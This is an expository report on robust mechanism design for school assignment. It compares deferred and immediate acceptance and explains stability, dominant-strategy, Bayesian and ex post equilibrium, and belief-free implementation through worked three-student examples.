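# Robust mechanism design for student assignment: what a wide range of possible student types implies for equilibrium behaviour

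## Types, assignment rules and equilibrium: the background

Student assignment, or school choice, allocates public school places using ranked lists that families submit. The places are free, so prices cannot ration popular schools. Instead, the school authority publishes a rule that combines the families' lists with an official ranking of the applicants at each school. Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies such rules, chiefly by working out how people who understand a rule will respond to it. Robust mechanism design does the same for a designer who knows little about those people. The designer may know, for example, which preferences they could have, but not which they do have or how likely each is.

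Boston faced this problem in the early 2000s. Each spring, families with a child entering kindergarten or grades 1, 6 or 9 ranked up to five schools. The district had already set the order in which each school would consider applicants, with siblings of current pupils and children from the walk zone near the front and a lottery number to break ties. It could not observe families' true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that some families ranked schools tactically. The district had encouraged this in its own guide by advising parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" if they wanted a better chance at their first choice. The district had to publish its rule before it saw any lists, and the lists it received depended on that rule.

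### Three students, three schools

In game theory, a player's type is their private information (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Static Games with Incomplete Information*). In school assignment, this is what a family knows and the district does not. Papers on school assignment define types differently depending on the question. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022), a type is a strict ranking, such as "South, then North, then East". In *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022), a type also includes how much the student values each school and her priority score there. A type profile consists of one type for each student, as in the table below. An assignment rule, or mechanism, is a function from submitted lists to an assignment. One of the simplest is "let students pick in order of a lottery number". A strategy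 is a function from a student's possible types to lists, such as "whatever I prefer, put the nearest school first".

Suppose a district has three students, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and three schools with one seat each.

| Student | True preferences, best first | Score at North | Score at South | Score at East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | South, North, East | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Ben | North, South, East | 30 | 90 | 90 |
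| Cleo | North, South, East | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The names and numbers are illustrative, but the orderings come from an example by Alvin Roth. *School Choice*, the 2003 paper in which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez brought mechanism design to this problem, uses the same example. The scores are priorities set by state law or district policy, not the schools' preferences. A higher score means that the school must consider the student earlier, and the schools make no choices.

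David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised deferred acceptance (DA) in 1962. Students work down their lists, applying to one school at a time, while each school holds its best applicants so far. If all three students submit their true preferences, DA runs as follows.

1. Ana applies to South; Ben and Cleo apply to North. South holds Ana. North holds Cleo, who has 60 points there, and rejects Ben, who has 30.
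2. Ben applies to South, where his 90 points beat Ana's 60. South now holds Ben and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to North, where her 90 points beat Cleo's 60. North now holds Ana and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to South, which keeps Ben.
5. Cleo applies to East, which has an empty seat. No student is left without a place, so the procedure stops and every acceptance becomes final.

Ana goes to North, Ben to South and Cleo to East.

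Immediate acceptance (IA), the rule Boston was using, makes acceptances final in each round. On the same lists, South admits Ana in the first round and North admits Cleo. Ben then applies to South, his second choice, but its seat is taken, and in the third round he gets East, his last choice. Although he has the highest score at South, he misses its seat because he applied to North first. Under DA, applying to North first did not hurt him, because South had accepted Ana only tentatively when he applied there.

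### Stability, cutoffs and feasible schools

Ben's grievance under IA is an example of a justified complaint. A student has a justified complaint if she prefers some school to her own and that school either has an empty seat or has admitted a student with a lower score than hers. An assignment is stable if no student has a justified complaint and no student is placed in a school she would rather refuse.

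Stability can also be defined using cutoffs, which is often easier to work with. A full school's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admits, and a school with seats to spare has a cutoff of zero. A school is feasible for a student if her score there meets the cutoff. Artemov and colleagues call an outcome stable when every student gets her favourite feasible school, which is equivalent to there being no justified complaints. To see why, suppose a student prefers some school to her own. If that school is not feasible for her, everyone it admitted outscores her, so her complaint is not justified. If it is feasible, either it has room or, since there are no ties, she outscores its lowest-scoring student, and in both cases her complaint is justified.

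In the DA outcome, the cutoffs are 90 at North, 90 at South and 30 at East. Ana can reach North and East and is assigned North. Ben can reach South and East and is assigned South. Cleo can reach only East. In the IA outcome, the cutoffs are 60, 60 and 90, so Ben can reach South but is not assigned to it.

Cutoffs also behave rather like prices. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) restates Azevedo and Leshno's result that an assignment is stable if and only if its cutoffs clear the market. Cutoffs clear the market if, when each student asks for her favourite feasible school, the number asking for each school equals its capacity. The IA cutoffs do not clear the market, because both Ana and Ben ask for South's single seat and nobody asks for East's.

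Stability can rule out swaps that would help some students and hurt none. After DA, Ana and Ben would both be happier if they swapped schools, and Cleo would be no worse off. But the new assignment would be unstable, because Ben would be in North with 30 points while Cleo, with 60, would be in East and prefer North. Gale and Shapley showed that every student likes her DA school at least as much as the one she would get in any other stable assignment. All of this assumes that students submit truthful lists, which they may or may not have reason to do.

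### Dominant strategies

A list is a best response to the other students' lists if no other list would get the student a school she prefers. When all three students list truthfully under IA, Ana's list is a best response because it gets her South, her favourite. One list weakly dominates another if it never gets the student a worse school, whatever the others submit, and sometimes gets her a better one. Under DA, Ben's true list weakly dominates a list with East on top. In the market above, he would lose his place at South if he put East first.

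A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative in every case. Jackson, in *A Brief Introduction to the Basics of Game Theory*, writes the condition as

u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ u_i(a′_i, a_−i) for every a′_i and every a_−i,

where u_i is the payoff of player i, a_i her action, a′_i any other action open to her, and a_−i the actions of everyone else. A student with a dominant strategy does not need to predict anything. When truthful listing is dominant for every student, economists call the rule strategy-proof.

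Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981, and Roth in 1982, that DA is strategy-proof for students. Informally, this is because a student rejected by one school keeps her priority at the schools further down her list. Gonczarowski and colleagues give a tidier argument using a student's menu, the set of schools she could obtain by submitting some list while everyone else's lists stay the same. To find Ben's menu, we remove him from the market and have the schools make the offers, each working down its priority order while students hold the best offer they have received. Ana ends up with South, Cleo with North, and East with nobody. Ben's menu consists of every school that got nobody in this trial run and every school that ranks him above the student it got. It therefore includes East, and South, where he outranks Ana, but not North, where Cleo outranks him.

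Ben's own list played no part in that calculation, so he cannot change his menu by misreporting. DA then assigns him whichever school on the menu he ranked highest. A true list therefore gets him the best school he could have had. (That DA always works this way is a theorem, and its proof takes more effort than the argument it supports.)

Truthful reporting is only *weakly* dominant, though. Cleo's menu in this market contains only East, so she will get East with any complete list. All six complete lists, including her true one, are therefore best responses.

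IA is not strategy-proof, as Ben's case shows. If he ranks South first while Ana and Cleo stay truthful, South admits him in the first round instead of Ana, whereas his truthful list got him East. More generally, under IA a school that fills up with first choices admits no one who ranked it second. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give the example of Boston's Lyndon elementary school, which had 50 places. It was the first choice of 151 students and the second choice of 45, and those 45 could not have got in however high their priority. The Boston School Committee voted in July 2005 to replace IA with DA, and a large part of the case for the change was that families would no longer need to rank schools strategically.

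### Nash and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Without a dominant strategy, predicting behaviour requires an assumption about what each student expects of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. The inequality is the same as for a dominant strategy, but it has to hold only against the strategies the others actually use. Truthful listing by all three students is not a Nash equilibrium under IA, because Ben would rather put South first. If Ben puts South first, Ana puts North first, and Cleo lists truthfully, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because none of them can gain by changing only their own list.

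To reason this way, Ben has to know what Ana and Cleo will submit, which he wouldn't know in a real district. Bayesian Nash equilibrium replaces that knowledge with probabilities. Each student knows her own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. For each type she might have, her strategy must maximize her expected payoff given the others' strategies. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Fundamental Solution Concepts* that these beliefs need not agree in general, but that economists usually derive them all from a common prior, a single probability distribution over types that each player updates when she learns her own type. Assuming a common prior is convenient, but it is a strong assumption.

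A small change to the example shows that whether truthful listing is an equilibrium can depend on the probabilities of the types. Suppose Ben values North at 10, South at 6 and East at 0, and Cleo likes North best with probability p and East best otherwise. The rule is IA, and Ana and Cleo list truthfully. If Ben also lists truthfully, he gets North when Cleo wants East. When Cleo wants North, she gets it, Ana already has South, and Ben is left with East. His true list is therefore worth 10(1 − p) on average, while putting South first is worth 6 for certain. When all three list truthfully, Ana and Cleo always get their favourite schools, so neither has reason to change. Truthful listing by everyone is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exactly when p is at most 0.4.

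A district that cannot assign a value to p cannot tell which case it is in, but it may still know which type profiles are possible. These profiles make up the designer's set. The corresponding concept is ex post equilibrium, in which strategies must remain best responses at every type profile in the set.

### What students submit and where they end up

A market can have many equilibria in which students submit different lists but receive the same assignment. This happens under IA in the original market, where every student's type is known to all. In any Nash equilibrium, Ana must put North first, because otherwise Cleo could take North by putting it first. Ben must put South first, because otherwise Ana could take South. Cleo can submit any of the six orderings, since all of them send her to East. That makes 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 equilibria among the 216 possible combinations of complete lists.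 Ana and Ben do not report their true favourites in any of them, yet all 24 produce the same stable assignment that DA produced from true lists.

Ergin and Sönmez (2003), in *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, tabulated all 216 combinations for a market that differs from this one only in its labels and in the priorities at the unpopular school. They also proved that the pattern holds in general, meaning that the Nash equilibrium assignments under IA are exactly the stable ones. If an assignment is not stable, some student has a justified complaint about a school and could have had a seat there by listing it first, so the lists behind that assignment were not an equilibrium. Conversely, any stable assignment is an equilibrium outcome when every student lists her assigned school first. Everyone gets in during round one, and a student who tries for a school she prefers finds it full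 of first-choice applicants with higher priority. This result assumes that each student knows everyone else's preferences and priorities, which Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, consider "very restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice".

Nash equilibrium determines less under DA, even though DA is the rule with a dominant strategy. Let Ana and Ben list truthfully and let Cleo put East first. Ana gets South, Ben gets North, and none of the three could do better by submitting a different list. If Cleo applied to North, she would displace Ben, who would displace Ana from South, who would then displace Cleo from North. So these lists also form a Nash equilibrium, but its outcome is unstable because Cleo outscores Ben at North. Artemov and colleagues use a version of this example to make the same point. Under DA, the lists and the assignment are both determined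 if every student plays her dominant strategy, but neither is if students merely play best responses to one another at a known type profile.

A researcher who wants to infer families' preferences from the lists they submit needs a theory that predicts those lists, and there is growing evidence that students misreport even under DA. A district that wants to forecast who will attend which school needs to predict only the assignment, which it can do reliably while knowing very little about what any particular family will submit.

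## A designer who knows only which types are possible

Under IA, Ben's best list depended on p, the probability that Cleo likes North best. To predict Bayesian Nash behaviour, a district needs a number like p for every family, and the families must hold the beliefs the district assumes they hold. Three students ranking three schools can form 216 type profiles, so a prior over the profiles consists of 215 separate probabilities. With ten schools, a single family has 3,628,800 possible rankings. Zhang and Zhou (2025) observe that some of the uncertainty policymakers face is too complex to form beliefs over, and families' preferences over schools seem to be an example.

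### Why a single prior asks too much

If a modeller assumes a convenient distribution of types, the rule that looks best may depend on that distribution in ways nobody would accept in practice. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) illustrates this with an auction. Two buyers each have a private value between 0 and 1 for an object. With probability 1/2 the values are independent draws, and otherwise they are identical. The seller asks both buyers for their values and sells to the one who reports the higher value, at that price. He also makes each buyer accept a side bet, in which she pays him 1 if the two reports differ and receives 1 if they match.

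A truthful buyer wins the bet half the time, so it costs her nothing on average. A buyer who understates her value will almost surely fail to match the other report, so she loses more on the bet than she could save on the price. Both buyers therefore tell the truth, and the seller collects the full value of the object. But if the buyers think that a match has probability 0.45, the bet costs each of them 0.1 on average. Whoever gets the object pays her full value for it, so neither buyer has a profit to offset this loss, and neither will take part.

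Nobody runs auctions like this, and Carroll notes that the economists who discovered such schemes did not recommend them. The schemes are useful as a warning about the model, one that economists usually trace to Robert Wilson. The "Wilson doctrine" is the advice to rely less on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from a 1987 passage in which Wilson conceded that trading rules are often common knowledge but said that one player's probabilities about another's preferences are not. He expected game theory to progress by "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Boston fits his description well, because the district published its rule but nobody published what families in one neighbourhood believed about families in the next.

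Brooks (2026), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, traces the idea of describing the designer's knowledge by a set to Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the field. In 1972 Hurwicz imagined an organizer who knows a class of admissible environments but has no probabilities within it. He mentioned both an expected-value criterion and a worst-case one. Economists took up the expected-value criterion in the 1970s and 1980s and, by Brooks's account, largely ignored the worst-case one until the 2000s. According to Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Soviet researchers did use the worst case. Those working on the theory of active systems, which V. N. Burkov began in Moscow in 1969, historically described unknown types by a set with no distribution on it and judged rules by their worst case.

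### Preferences, beliefs and type spaces

Designing a mechanism without a prior requires distinguishing what a student wants from what she believes about the other students. The usual models combine the two. Bergemann and Morris call what she wants her payoff type, and "type" means payoff type throughout this report.

Suppose Ben still values North at 10, South at 6 and East at 0, but could be either an optimist, who thinks Cleo wants North with probability 0.2, or a pessimist, who puts the probability at 0.7. For the optimist, the true list is worth 8 on average, against 6 for putting South first, so he submits it. For the pessimist, the true list is worth only 3 on average, so he puts South first. The district could therefore see either list from Ben, even though his preferences are the same in both cases.

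A type space records both pieces of information. It gives each student i a set T_i of complete descriptions. Each description t_i specifies

- a type θ_i, which here is a ranking of schools, with numerical values where the analysis needs them;
- a probability distribution over the other students' complete descriptions.

This distribution covers the other students' full descriptions, so it also determines what student i thinks they believe, what she thinks they think she believes, and so on without end. John Harsanyi introduced the device in 1967 and 1968. Bergemann and Morris credit him with the insight that assuming less common knowledge amounts to using a larger type space.

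Most applied models use a small type space, in which each preference comes with exactly one belief. Carroll's auction depends on this, because the side bet relies on a buyer's value revealing what she thinks about her rival. Bergemann and Morris cite work by Zvika Neeman showing that such schemes no longer extract the full surplus when this one-to-one connection is missing.

### Ex post equilibrium

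One response is to look for strategies that work whatever the beliefs are. Let Θ be the designer's set, let s_i(θ_i) be the list that student i submits when her type is θ_i, and let u_i(m, θ_i) be her payoff when the submitted lists are m. The strategies form an ex post equilibrium if, for each student i and each profile θ in Θ,

u_i(s(θ), θ_i) ≥ u_i(m_i, s_−i(θ_−i), θ_i) for every report m_i.

This condition doesn't involve probabilities. If a student submitted her list and then learned everyone else's type, she would still not want to change it. Ex post equilibrium is weaker than dominance, however, because it relies on the other students following their strategies. The idea dates from 1983, when Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson called it uniform incentive compatibility, according to *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020).

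If Θ contains a single type profile, an ex post equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium at that profile. Each profile added to Θ adds inequalities that the strategies must satisfy and removes none, so strategies that fail on a small set also fail on any larger set that contains it.

An ex post equilibrium is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any beliefs that give positive probability only to profiles in Θ, because a list that is at least as good as the alternatives at every profile is also at least as good on average, whatever the weights. The converse is much less obvious. A district might be content with a rule that works under all beliefs, even if families' lists vary with those beliefs, as Ben's did. It is not clear that such a district has any use for an equilibrium that does not depend on beliefs.

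### Must a rule that works for all beliefs work ex post?

Bergemann and Morris (2005) answered this question in *Robust Mechanism Design*. They start with a goal, which assigns to each type profile the outcomes that the designer would accept. A rule implements the goal if it has an equilibrium that produces an acceptable outcome at every profile. (Full implementation is stricter and requires this of every equilibrium.) They ask whether a goal that can be implemented on every possible type space, perhaps by a different rule on each, can always be implemented in ex post equilibrium.

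The answer is yes for a social choice function, which is a goal with exactly one acceptable outcome at each profile. Write f(θ) for its outcome at θ, and suppose that any student's possible types can occur together with any of the others'. Take a student of type θ_i and any types θ_−i for the rest. In some type space, this student is certain that the others' types are θ_−i. In equilibrium she must be willing to behave as her own type does rather than imitate any other type θ_i′. Because f is single-valued, these two choices lead to f(θ_i, θ_−i) and f(θ_i′, θ_−i), whatever anybody believes. She must therefore like the first outcome at least as much as the second. Repeating the argument for every student and every profile gives the ex post inequalities.

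The argument fails when several outcomes are acceptable, because the rule can then let beliefs decide among them. Carroll adapts an example from Bergemann and Morris in which this happens. A planner must choose one of six outcomes for two people. Person 1 is either high or low, person 2 is either left or right, and each knows only their own type. The planner accepts these outcomes:

| | Person 2 is left | Person 2 is right |
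|---|---|---|
| Person 1 is high | P or Q | P′ or Q′ |
| Person 1 is low | R | R′ |

The payoffs are:

| | P | Q | R | P′ | Q′ | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, high | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 1, low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2, left | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2, right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

No rule achieves this goal ex post. A high person 1 can always pretend to be low and get 0. To keep her honest, the planner has to choose P when person 2 is left and Q′ when he is right, since the other acceptable outcomes give her −1. But then a left person 2 who faces a high person 1 gets 1 from P if he is honest and 2 from Q′ if he claims to be right, so he lies.

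Yet a simple rule achieves the goal under any beliefs. Person 1 chooses a letter, and person 2 then decides whether the outcome is the primed or the unprimed version. A left person 2 prefers the unprimed version of every letter, and a right one prefers the primed version. Suppose a high person 1 assigns probability q to person 2 being left. Choosing P is worth 3q − 1 to her and choosing Q is worth 2 − 3q. The better of the two is worth at least 1/2, while R is worth 0. She therefore chooses P or Q, depending on her beliefs, and the planner accepts either, so the rule works without the planner ever learning q.

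Bergemann and Morris's equivalence holds in environments they call separable. These include environments where the goal is single-valued and those where the designer can set money payments freely. The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance. In the general condition, as Brooks states it, an outcome consists of a common part and a separate part for each person. The goal must allow only one choice of the common part at each profile, the designer must be able to set each person's part independently of the others, and each person must care only about the common part and her own.

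School places do not split up in this way, because a seat that goes to Ana cannot also go to Ben. A school district can still treat the whole assignment as the common part, but its goal must then specify a single assignment for each profile. "The assignment that DA produces from true preferences" meets this requirement. The theorem does not cover the goal "any stable assignment", because a profile can have several stable assignments.

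### From ex post equilibrium to dominant strategies

School choice models usually assume private values, meaning that a student's payoff depends only on her own preferences and the school she gets. Under this assumption, a truthful ex post equilibrium is often also a dominant-strategy equilibrium.

The designer's set is a product set if the types that are possible for individual students are possible in every combination. If truthful listing is an ex post equilibrium on such a set, it is also dominant. Whatever Ben's type is, the other students can have any combination of their possible types, and Ben's true list is a best response to the truthful lists for each combination. Ben cares only about which school he gets, so his true list would still be a best response if those same lists were dishonest. It is therefore best against any lists that the other students' possible types might submit.

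The argument fails without private values. Suppose a family new to the city would treat another family's high opinion of a school as evidence that the school is good. The ex post condition then covers only cases in which the other family reports its true opinion, not those in which it misreports.

Sets that are not products are easy to find. If the priority at a school is a student's rank in an exam, two students cannot both be first. If the district knows that only one of two new schools will be popular, but doesn't know which, it can rule out profiles in which half the city wants each. On such sets, truthful listing can be an ex post equilibrium under a rule that is not strategy-proof.

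### A growing set under IA

IA provides an example. Three students compete for schools a, b and c, with one seat each. The district knows the priorities:

| School | Highest score | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | student 1 | student 3 | student 2 |
| b | student 3 | student 2 | student 1 |
| c | student 1 | student 2 | student 3 |

In a small example, the district knows that student 1 likes a best, student 2 likes b best and student 3 likes c best, but not how they rank their other two schools. The possible types form a product set of eight profiles. At each profile, if all three students are truthful, each gets her first choice in the first round. No student can gain by changing her list, so truthful listing is an ex post equilibrium.

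Truthful listing is also dominant, but only against lists that these types could truthfully submit, and the application form accepts any ranking. Suppose student 1 lists c first, against his own interest, and student 2 lists b first. If student 3 truthfully lists c, b, a, she loses c to student 1 and b to student 2 and ends up at a. She could have had b by listing it first. Full strategy-proofness would require truthful listing to be an ex post equilibrium on the set of all 216 profiles.

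Now let the set contain every profile in which the three first choices differ. These 48 profiles do not form a product set, because any student might rank a first but no two can do so in the same profile. Truthful listing is still an ex post equilibrium, for the same reason as before. The district needs to know almost nothing about each student's preferences, provided it is sure that no two students have the same first choice.

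One extra profile destroys the equilibrium. Let student 3 rank the schools a, b, c, and let student 2 like b best. The set already contains a profile in which these two have these preferences and student 1 wants c. Add one in which student 1 wants a instead. If the other two are truthful, student 3 gets:

| Student 1's first choice | Student 3 lists a, b, c | Student 3 lists b first |
|---|---|---|
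| c | a | b |
| a | c | b |

If student 3 lists a first when student 1 also wants a, she loses the seat to him, and by the second round student 2 has taken b. She should have listed b first, since she outscores student 2. When student 1 wants c, nobody else asks for a, so student 3 would get a seat there by listing a first and misses it if she lists b first. She has the same type in both profiles, so she has to submit the same list, and no list is best in both.

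The equilibrium would still fail if the other two behaved strategically. Ergin and Sönmez proved that every Nash equilibrium under IA leads to a stable assignment, and an ex post equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium at each profile. When student 1 wants a, the only stable assignment gives b to student 3, who can keep student 2 out of b only by listing it first. When student 1 wants c, the only stable assignment gives student 3 a, but she would get b by listing it first. IA therefore has no ex post equilibrium, truthful or otherwise, on any set that contains both profiles.

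Under DA, truthful listing is a dominant strategy, so it would still be an ex post equilibrium if the set grew to all 216 profiles.

### Other ways to model a set of possibilities

Ex post equilibrium treats every profile in the designer's set equally, even one that the district thinks barely possible. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, let the designer's ignorance vary by degrees. In their model, each type of each person has a set of beliefs, and the truth must be the best report on average under every belief in the set. If the set contains only one belief, this is the usual Bayesian condition. If it contains all beliefs, the condition becomes the ex post one, because the set then includes certainty about each possible state of the world.

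Their main example mixes a reference belief with an arbitrary one that has weight ε. Ben the optimist's reference belief is that Cleo wants North with probability 0.2, and the mixture can raise this probability to at most 0.2 + 0.8ε. Telling the truth is best for Ben as long as the probability is at most 0.4, so he will tell the truth under every belief in the set exactly when ε is at most 0.25. Within that limit, the district can predict his list correctly even if it is fairly wrong about his beliefs.

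Lopomo and colleagues find no such tolerance in auctions. If buyers' values form a continuum and certain smoothness, monotonicity and belief conditions hold, even a tiny ε rules out every auction that is not ex post incentive compatible. The two cases differ in how much each person stands to lose by lying. Ben's true list is worth 8 to him and the alternative 6, so a small error in the designer's assumptions would not make him lie. A buyer with a value of 0.500 gains almost nothing by being honest instead of claiming 0.499, so a small error can change which report she prefers. Since students choose from a finite number of lists, they will often be in Ben's position.

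In 2011, Jing Chen and Silvio Micali published work that attached the sets to the players instead of the designer. Each player has a set of types that she thinks the others might have, with no probabilities and no guarantee that the set contains the truth. The designer does not know these sets but tries to use them. Chen and Micali's main application is an auction that uses what bidders know about each other to guarantee revenue of roughly the second-highest value, and sometimes raises much more. In the IA example, student 3 would list a first if she had ruled out that student 1 wants a, and b first if she were sure that he does. If she considers both possible, her set does not determine which school she should list first, because each list is better in one case.

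Players who know only which types are possible can still choose by worst-case reasoning. In a "robust game", which Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced in 2006, each player makes her lowest possible payoff as high as she can. When every player does this given the others' choices, the result is a robust-optimization equilibrium. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium, because a school list that does at least as well as any other in every case also has a worst-case payoff at least as high as any other's. A robust-optimization equilibrium need not be an ex post equilibrium. This weaker requirement is a large part of the concept's appeal, because Crespi and colleagues show that a robust-optimization equilibrium exists under standard conditions.

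On the two profiles that caused the trouble under IA, the worst case for student 3 is c if she lists a first and b if she lists b first. She therefore lists b first, the other two list truthfully, and this is a robust-optimization equilibrium. But when student 1 wants c, student 3 gets b and student 2 gets a, although all three could have had their first choices. Crespi and colleagues show that players in such an equilibrium could each gain at most some amount ε if they knew the true payoffs, and they interpret ε as what players lose by being cautious. Here ε is the difference, to student 3, between a and b. Some parents may be this cautious, but it is a strong assumption to make about families in general, and not obviously a weaker one than assuming a prior.

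The word "robust" has several meanings. Lopomo and colleagues apply it to truth-telling that stays optimal under every belief in a set, and Aghassi and Bertsimas to play that maximizes each player's worst-case payoff. In Bergemann and Morris (2009), robust implementation means that every equilibrium comes close to the designer's goal whatever people believe. In a literature that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris began in 1997 and *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) continues, an equilibrium is robust if all games with slightly different information have an equilibrium close to it. From here on, this report uses "robust equilibrium" only as Artemov, Che and He define it: for any small amount, every student's expected payoff in a large enough market is within that amount of the best she could get.

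### Is belief-free equilibrium too much to ask?

Carroll considers the conditions behind the Bergemann–Morris equivalence fairly restrictive, and Brooks thinks robustness may not mean ex post or dominant-strategy implementation at all. When the equivalence conditions fail, a designer can sometimes do better by letting outcomes depend on beliefs, even if she knows nothing about those beliefs and judges every rule by its worst case.

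Carroll describes an example from voting by Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith. If the strength of voters' preferences matters and the rule may use chance, essentially the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, in which a voter drawn at random picks the outcome. Börgers and Smith let the voters look for a compromise first but give each of them a veto that brings back random dictatorship. No voter can do worse than under random dictatorship, whatever her preferences and beliefs, and for some beliefs she does strictly better. A designer who insists on strategy-proofness has to give up this improvement.

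The results for auctions are mixed. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely studied a seller who has a prior over buyers' values but does not know what the buyers believe about each other. Under a regularity condition on the prior, no auction guarantees her more expected revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction, but without that condition some auctions can.

The most damaging result for ex post equilibrium concerns interdependent values, where one person's information affects how much another person values the outcome. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that, in a broad class of such settings, the only ex post rules are those that choose the same outcome whatever people report. Carroll adds that ex post equilibrium requires the designer to specify exactly what kind of information people have about their own payoffs, and that this is hard to imagine in practice except under private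 values.

Much of this criticism does not apply to school assignment. With private values, Jehiel and colleagues' impossibility result does not hold, and DA has a truthful ex post equilibrium on every set of preferences. Carroll considers dominant strategies especially natural in matching, where preferences have little structure and there is no obvious way to form a prior. He also thinks strategy-proofness may be easier to explain to policymakers than a Bayesian analysis. A district that finds the requirement too strong need not impose it on every possible profile. Restricting the profiles to the 48 with distinct first choices was enough to support truthful listing under IA, although a district would have to be very confident to rely on such a restriction.

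The assumption of private values is the weakest part of this defence. Parents learn about schools from one another, and a family that would change its ranking after seeing its neighbours' lists does not have private values in the theory's sense. Truthful listing under DA is not a dominant strategy for such a family, because its best list depends on what the neighbours know. The Börgers–Smith example also leaves open whether a district could do better than DA. DA ignores how strongly a family prefers one school to another, so a rule that responds to families' beliefs and the strength of their preferences might serve them better on average, if the district could accept not knowing what they will submit.

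## Why rich uncertainty eliminates fragile best responses

Truthful listing is always an equilibrium under DA, so DA achieves what economists call partial implementation. It does not achieve full implementation, because it also allows the unstable equilibrium in which Cleo put East first.

Cleo's list was a best response only because she knew exactly what Ana and Ben would submit. It was a fragile best response, meaning a report that is optimal at one possible profile but strictly worse than some other report at a different one. If Cleo is unsure what the others will submit, such a list may give her a worse outcome than another list would.

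### The expected-loss argument

Suppose a student's true list weakly dominates another list, m. Whatever the others submit, the truth never gets her a worse school than m does. Suppose also that against one particular combination of the others' lists, r*, the truth gets her a better school, which is worth d more to her. If she thinks r* has probability p, then submitting m instead of the truth costs her, on average,

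Σ_r P(r) × [u(truth, r) − u(m, r)] ≥ p × d,

where the sum runs over every combination r of the others' lists. No term in the sum is negative, and the term for r* is p × d. If p is positive, m is therefore not a best response. With d = 10 and p = 0.001, for instance, the student gives up at least 0.01. Whether real students respond to losses that small is a separate question.

The district needs to know only that p is positive, not the exact value of p or d. Since this is a claim about what students consider possible, the argument suits a designer who has a set of possibilities but no prior over them.

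It does depend on weak dominance. Ben had no dominant list under IA, so a loss in one case could offset a gain in another.

The probability p also refers to the lists the other students submit, not to their types. This is easy to overlook because the two coincide when students list truthfully.

### A rejection chain that returns to its start

The standard example comes from Alvin Roth's 1982 paper *The Economics of Matching*. Students α, β and γ have the same preferences as Ana, Ben and Cleo, but the priorities differ slightly. Each school has one seat.

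| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| α's preferences | b | a | c |
| β's preferences | a | b | c |
| γ's preferences | a | b | c |
| Priority at a | α | γ | β |
| Priority at b | β | γ | α |
| Priority at c | α | β or γ | β or γ |

Suppose α and β list their preferences truthfully and γ lists only c. Each student applies to a different school, so deferred acceptance (DA) ends after one round, with α at b, β at a and γ at c. This assignment is unstable because γ prefers both a and b to c and has higher priority at each than the student admitted there.

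Submitting her true list would not help γ, because it would set off the same kind of rejection chain as Cleo's. γ displaces β from a, β displaces α from b, and α displaces γ from a. γ then fails to get into b and ends up back at c, while α and β have swapped schools, which produces the only stable assignment. Since α and β already had their favourite schools under the original lists, those lists are a Nash equilibrium with an unstable outcome.

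The same chain of displacements can occur in a larger market. Artemov and colleagues copy the example k times, so that there are k students of each kind and k seats at each school. If one γ student switches to her true list, she displaces a β student from school a, who displaces an α student from school b, who displaces another β student from school a. The chain continues until every α and β student has moved and the γ student who started it is at school c. With priority scores between 0 and 1, her switch raises the cutoffs at a and b from below 1/3 to above 2/3.

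The chain can return to γ only because the schools rank students differently. If a and b both ranked students by the same exam, each student in the chain would have a lower score than the student who displaced her, so the chain could never return. Guillaume Haeringer and Flip Klijn studied in 2009 which priorities rule out such equilibria. According to *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021), they found a necessary and sufficient condition for every equilibrium outcome to be stable, whatever the students' preferences. Most districts cannot choose priorities to rule out unstable outcomes, so it matters whether uncertainty can rule them out too.

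### Adding types for α

Suppose that γ is unsure what α will submit, while β still lists truthfully. The table shows which school γ gets.

| γ submits | α submits b-a-c | α submits b-c-a | α submits c-b-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only c | c | c | none |
| c-a-b | c | c | a |
| a-b-c (the truth) | c | a | a |

First suppose α has another possible type, which truthfully reports the preferences b-c-a. If γ is truthful and b rejects this type, α now applies to c instead of a, so γ keeps her place at a, her favourite school. Listing only c therefore lowers her expected payoff by the probability of this type times the difference in value between a and c. She will not do it, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

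But the new type need not report b-c-a. As long as γ lists only c, α gets b with either list, so this type can submit b-a-c and do just as well. γ then faces b-a-c from both types of α, and listing only c is a best response again. Enlarging the designer's set therefore does not eliminate the bad equilibrium, which is even an ex post equilibrium on the larger set. It also does more harm than before, because truthful lists from everyone would have given γ her first choice when α's true preferences are b-c-a.

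A type with a different favourite school loses more by imitating the others. Suppose α could also be of type c-b-a. This type has top priority at c and can get it only by putting it first. Listing c alone would then leave γ with no school when α is this type, so she has to change her list, but she can switch to c-a-b. If α puts c first, c rejects γ and she gets a. If α submits b-a-c, she gets c. Truthful reporting would get her the same school in each case. The two types of α that like b best can both still submit b-a-c, and the assignment is unstable whenever α is one of them.

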